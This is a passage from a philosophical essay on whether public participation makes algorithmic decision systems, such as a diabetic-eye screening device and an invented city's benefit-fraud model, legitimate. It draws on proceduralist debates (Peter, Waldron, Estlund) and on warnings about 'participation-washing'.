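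Holm gives a similar answer to people who want the program to explain its results. A patient choosing a treatment with her doctor needs reasons that relate to her own needs and values, but he thinks distributing appointments doesn't require them. He limits his conclusion to such referrals and allows that other requirements may matter elsewhere.

The answer to Paul is not very satisfying, since he is the one who may go blind. It also wouldn't work for the fraud model, because an official who stops a claimant's payments is accusing her of something and can't credibly tell her that the decision isn't about her.

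Even for referrals, Holm's conclusion does not settle who may decide, which Stone and Mittelstadt treat as a separate question. Holm says that anyone who values both accuracy and equal errors faces hard questions about how much of one to give up for the other. If the manufacturer answers them, patients can ask who put it in charge, however well the device performs. On the relational argument, they could also object that nobody listened to them.

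### Wrongful purposes, violated rights and systems that do not work

Participation can make a harmful system better at causing harm. *Power to the People?*, by Abeba Birhane and six colleagues, discusses group activities for documenting datasets. Participants have fixed tasks and little chance to question what the data is for. Better documentation is useful, but the paper points out that computer vision systems used to target refugees harm them no matter how well the systems perform. People who help improve the data for such a system may only help it find more refugees.

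A rough test for a wrongful purpose is to ask whether perfect accuracy would make the system better or worse. A perfect version of the invented city's model would flag the 300 fraudulent claimants and nobody else, which most claimants might welcome. Suppose the city instead wanted a program to find honest claimants who would give up their benefits if officials sent them enough threatening letters. Perfect accuracy would make that program worse. A panel could make the letters more polite, but the city would still be trying to take money from people entitled to it.

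A panel of claimants also can't waive other people's right to a hearing before the city stops their payments, because people can consent only for themselves. Rawls similarly argues that people who accept majority rule need not acquiesce in the denial of anyone's basic liberties.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a two-stage rule for evaluating AI. The evaluator first excludes any use that breaches minimum rights, then compares the remaining options on their performance and governance. The order can change the result. Suppose one plan scores 2 out of 10 for respecting rights, 10 for savings and 9 for public support, while another scores 6 on all three. The first plan has the higher average, 7 against 6, but if the minimum score for rights is 5, the evaluator excludes it before the comparison. Ahn's proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested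 it on a working system. Someone must also decide which rights to include and where to set the minimum, and most of the disagreement will be about those decisions.

Some systems don't work. Monaghan imagines a court that decides guilt by tossing a coin weighted to give the right verdict 50.01 percent of the time. He suspects that nobody would accept its verdicts as legitimate, and a referendum in favour of the coin wouldn't make them more acceptable to the defendants.

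A high accuracy figure can hide a similar failure. At the high threshold, the invented city's model wrongly flags 250 people and misses 150, so it classifies 96 percent of the 10,000 claimants correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would be wrong only about the 300 fraudulent claimants, making it 97 percent accurate. If the vendor tells the panel only that its model is 96 percent accurate, the panel can't judge whether the model is useful.

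A procedure can also be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. Monaghan's example is the Mercator projection, a common world map that correctly shows Germany as larger than Belgium but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa. Sailors have navigated with it successfully, but it exaggerates the size of places far from the equator, so anyone who knows how it works can predict the mistake. Similarly, a model trained mostly on data about settled tenants may work well for them and fail for people who move often. The city could have discovered this by testing the model on old files before using it to flag anyone.

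In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe a harder case, in which a mortgage lender's algorithm accurately predicts who will fail to repay. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find reliable, affordable childcare. Another poses the same risk but has faced no comparable disadvantage. The algorithm treats them alike, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is procedurally unjust because it ignores how an unjust society produced the mother's risk.

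They are right that the difference between the two applicants matters. It doesn't follow that the lender should give the mother a loan, since she could lose her home if she can't repay it. They accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm. A panel of applicants who could change only the lender's model could not provide the childcare.

### Whether a fair procedure must settle these questions too

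A strong proceduralist would object to all of this because people disagree about which purposes are wrong, what rights require and how many errors are too many. If the council's vote doesn't settle the movers' complaint, an unelected auditor, judge or philosopher must decide that the vote was unacceptable.

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, gives this position a theoretical basis. She holds that a democratic decision is legitimate if it results from a process that meets certain conditions of political and epistemic (knowledge-related) fairness. Her account uses no standard for good outcomes that is independent of the process.

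In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the related argument that courts should not be able to overrule legislation for violating rights. A blog post, *the leftliberalprogressivenon wingnut case against judicial review* (2009), summarises his reasoning. Even people who broadly agree on a list of rights disagree about how to interpret them, and democratic politics exists to settle such disagreements. An equal right to participate would mean little if specialists settled them instead. Judges also disagree, and often decide by majority vote, as everyone else does. Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, reports that Waldron finds the arguments about which institution gets better results inconclusive, but thinks the arguments about process overwhelmingly favour his position.

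Waldron argues against letting courts overrule legislatures in reasonably democratic societies with a commitment to rights. He does not object to courts reviewing whether the executive's actions are constitutional. A benefits office that buys a fraud model is part of the executive, so even on his view a court could examine the model, unless legislators had written its rules themselves.

Richard Fallon, who defends judicial review against Waldron, compares it to criminal trials. Trials favour the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If violating someone's rights is likewise worse than blocking a harmless law, it makes sense to let either of two bodies block a law. Suppose a legislature approves one in ten proposals that violate rights, and a court fails to stop three in ten of those. Then 3 percent of the proposals that violate rights get through,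 though the court will also block some good laws. This is a reason for a second check on the fraud model, even if judges are no wiser than councillors.

Estlund raises a more fundamental objection to pure proceduralism in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, arguing that some of democracy's value lies in using intelligence to decide what to do. Tossing a coin between two policies would give everyone's preferences equal weight, so if fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would be as good as a vote. Most people would much rather vote, and Estlund concludes that they must expect voting to find the right answer more often than chance would.

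Peter could reply that a coin toss is not fair in her sense, because it ignores what people know. But it is hard to say why a procedure should use people's knowledge unless doing so helps it get something right. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes*, a reply to the political theorist Russell Muirhead, also argues that the objections to other purely procedural theories apply to Peter's view.

Strong proceduralists also can't leave every question to a procedure, since people disagree about which procedures are fair. Peter's conditions of fairness and Waldron's equal right to participate are standards that no vote established. If the council voted to bar movers from all future votes, both philosophers would presumably say the council had acted wrongly, even if the vote itself was fair.

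Estlund requires only that a procedure do better than chance, which Monaghan thinks is far too little when a decision can kill people. He imagines a barista who guesses customers' orders using a coin that is very slightly better than chance. The barista is barely justified, if at all, in believing the result, and Monaghan thinks that a barely reliable political procedure gives its decisions little or no legitimacy. Measuring how often a legislature is right is nearly impossible because people disagree about the right answers. But a hospital can find out how often IDx-DR misses the disease by having specialists examine a sample of its patients. Monaghan's requirement is therefore much easier to apply to many AI workflows than to democracy as a whole.

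The proceduralists still have a good case where several answers are defensible. If patients disagree about how much accuracy to give up for more equal errors, a fair vote may be the best way to choose among the reasonable options. Rawls adds that people who accept the result of a vote agree to comply with it, but they don't have to agree that it is right. The losers can still say the majority was wrong, and the vote doesn't change how many patients the device misses.

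### When participation provides cover

People who have already made a bad decision may find it easier to carry out if they can say that others took part. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing". Many of their examples come from outside AI. International development agencies saw participation as a way to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and designers have used it when they expected the public to distrust a product. Some cities have begun to require workshops before they approve a building project. The experts who run these workshops may need them only for the permit, and can ignore what people say.

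*Power to the People?* gives an older example from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and existing customs. Local people seemed to take part in their own government, but the chiefs' authority served to enforce colonial rules. The paper also quotes Sherry Arnstein's warning that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered".

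Officials can use claimants' standing in a similar way when they consult them about software, although such a consultation is not colonial rule. Suppose the invented city signs its contract in March, asks 40 claimants in April to improve its letters, and tells the council in June that it developed the model with claimants. A councillor who had planned to ask whether the city had consulted claimants drops the question. When the movers complain, an official replies that people like them helped to design the system. Without the April meetings, the councillor would have asked her question, so the movers might have been better off if the city had not consulted claimants at all.

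The experiments on voice suggest why a consultation could weaken opposition, since having a say can make a procedure seem fairer even when it comes too late to affect the decision. But Sloane and colleagues and *Power to the People?* rely on history and argument, and neither paper measures how often this happens. A consultation may also strengthen opposition. Claimants who meet at a sham consultation can compare experiences and organise, and Amsterdam's Participation Council used its official position to tell the city to stop.

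An unsuccessful consultation isn't necessarily meant to deflect criticism, but it is more suspicious if officials cite it to answer an objection that participants never discussed. The forty people who edited letters did not approve how the model treats people who move. An honest report to the council would say that claimants advised on the letters but that nobody asked them whether to use the model.

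People can also withhold their endorsement by refusing to take part. In 2018, members of the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then kept the recordings from companies because they wanted Māori people to build any such tools and benefit most from them. *Power to the People?* counts collective refusal as a form of participation. Claimants who receive the April invitation could decline it and tell the council why. The letters might then stay confusing, and some claimants may reasonably decide that clearer letters are worth the risk of taking part.
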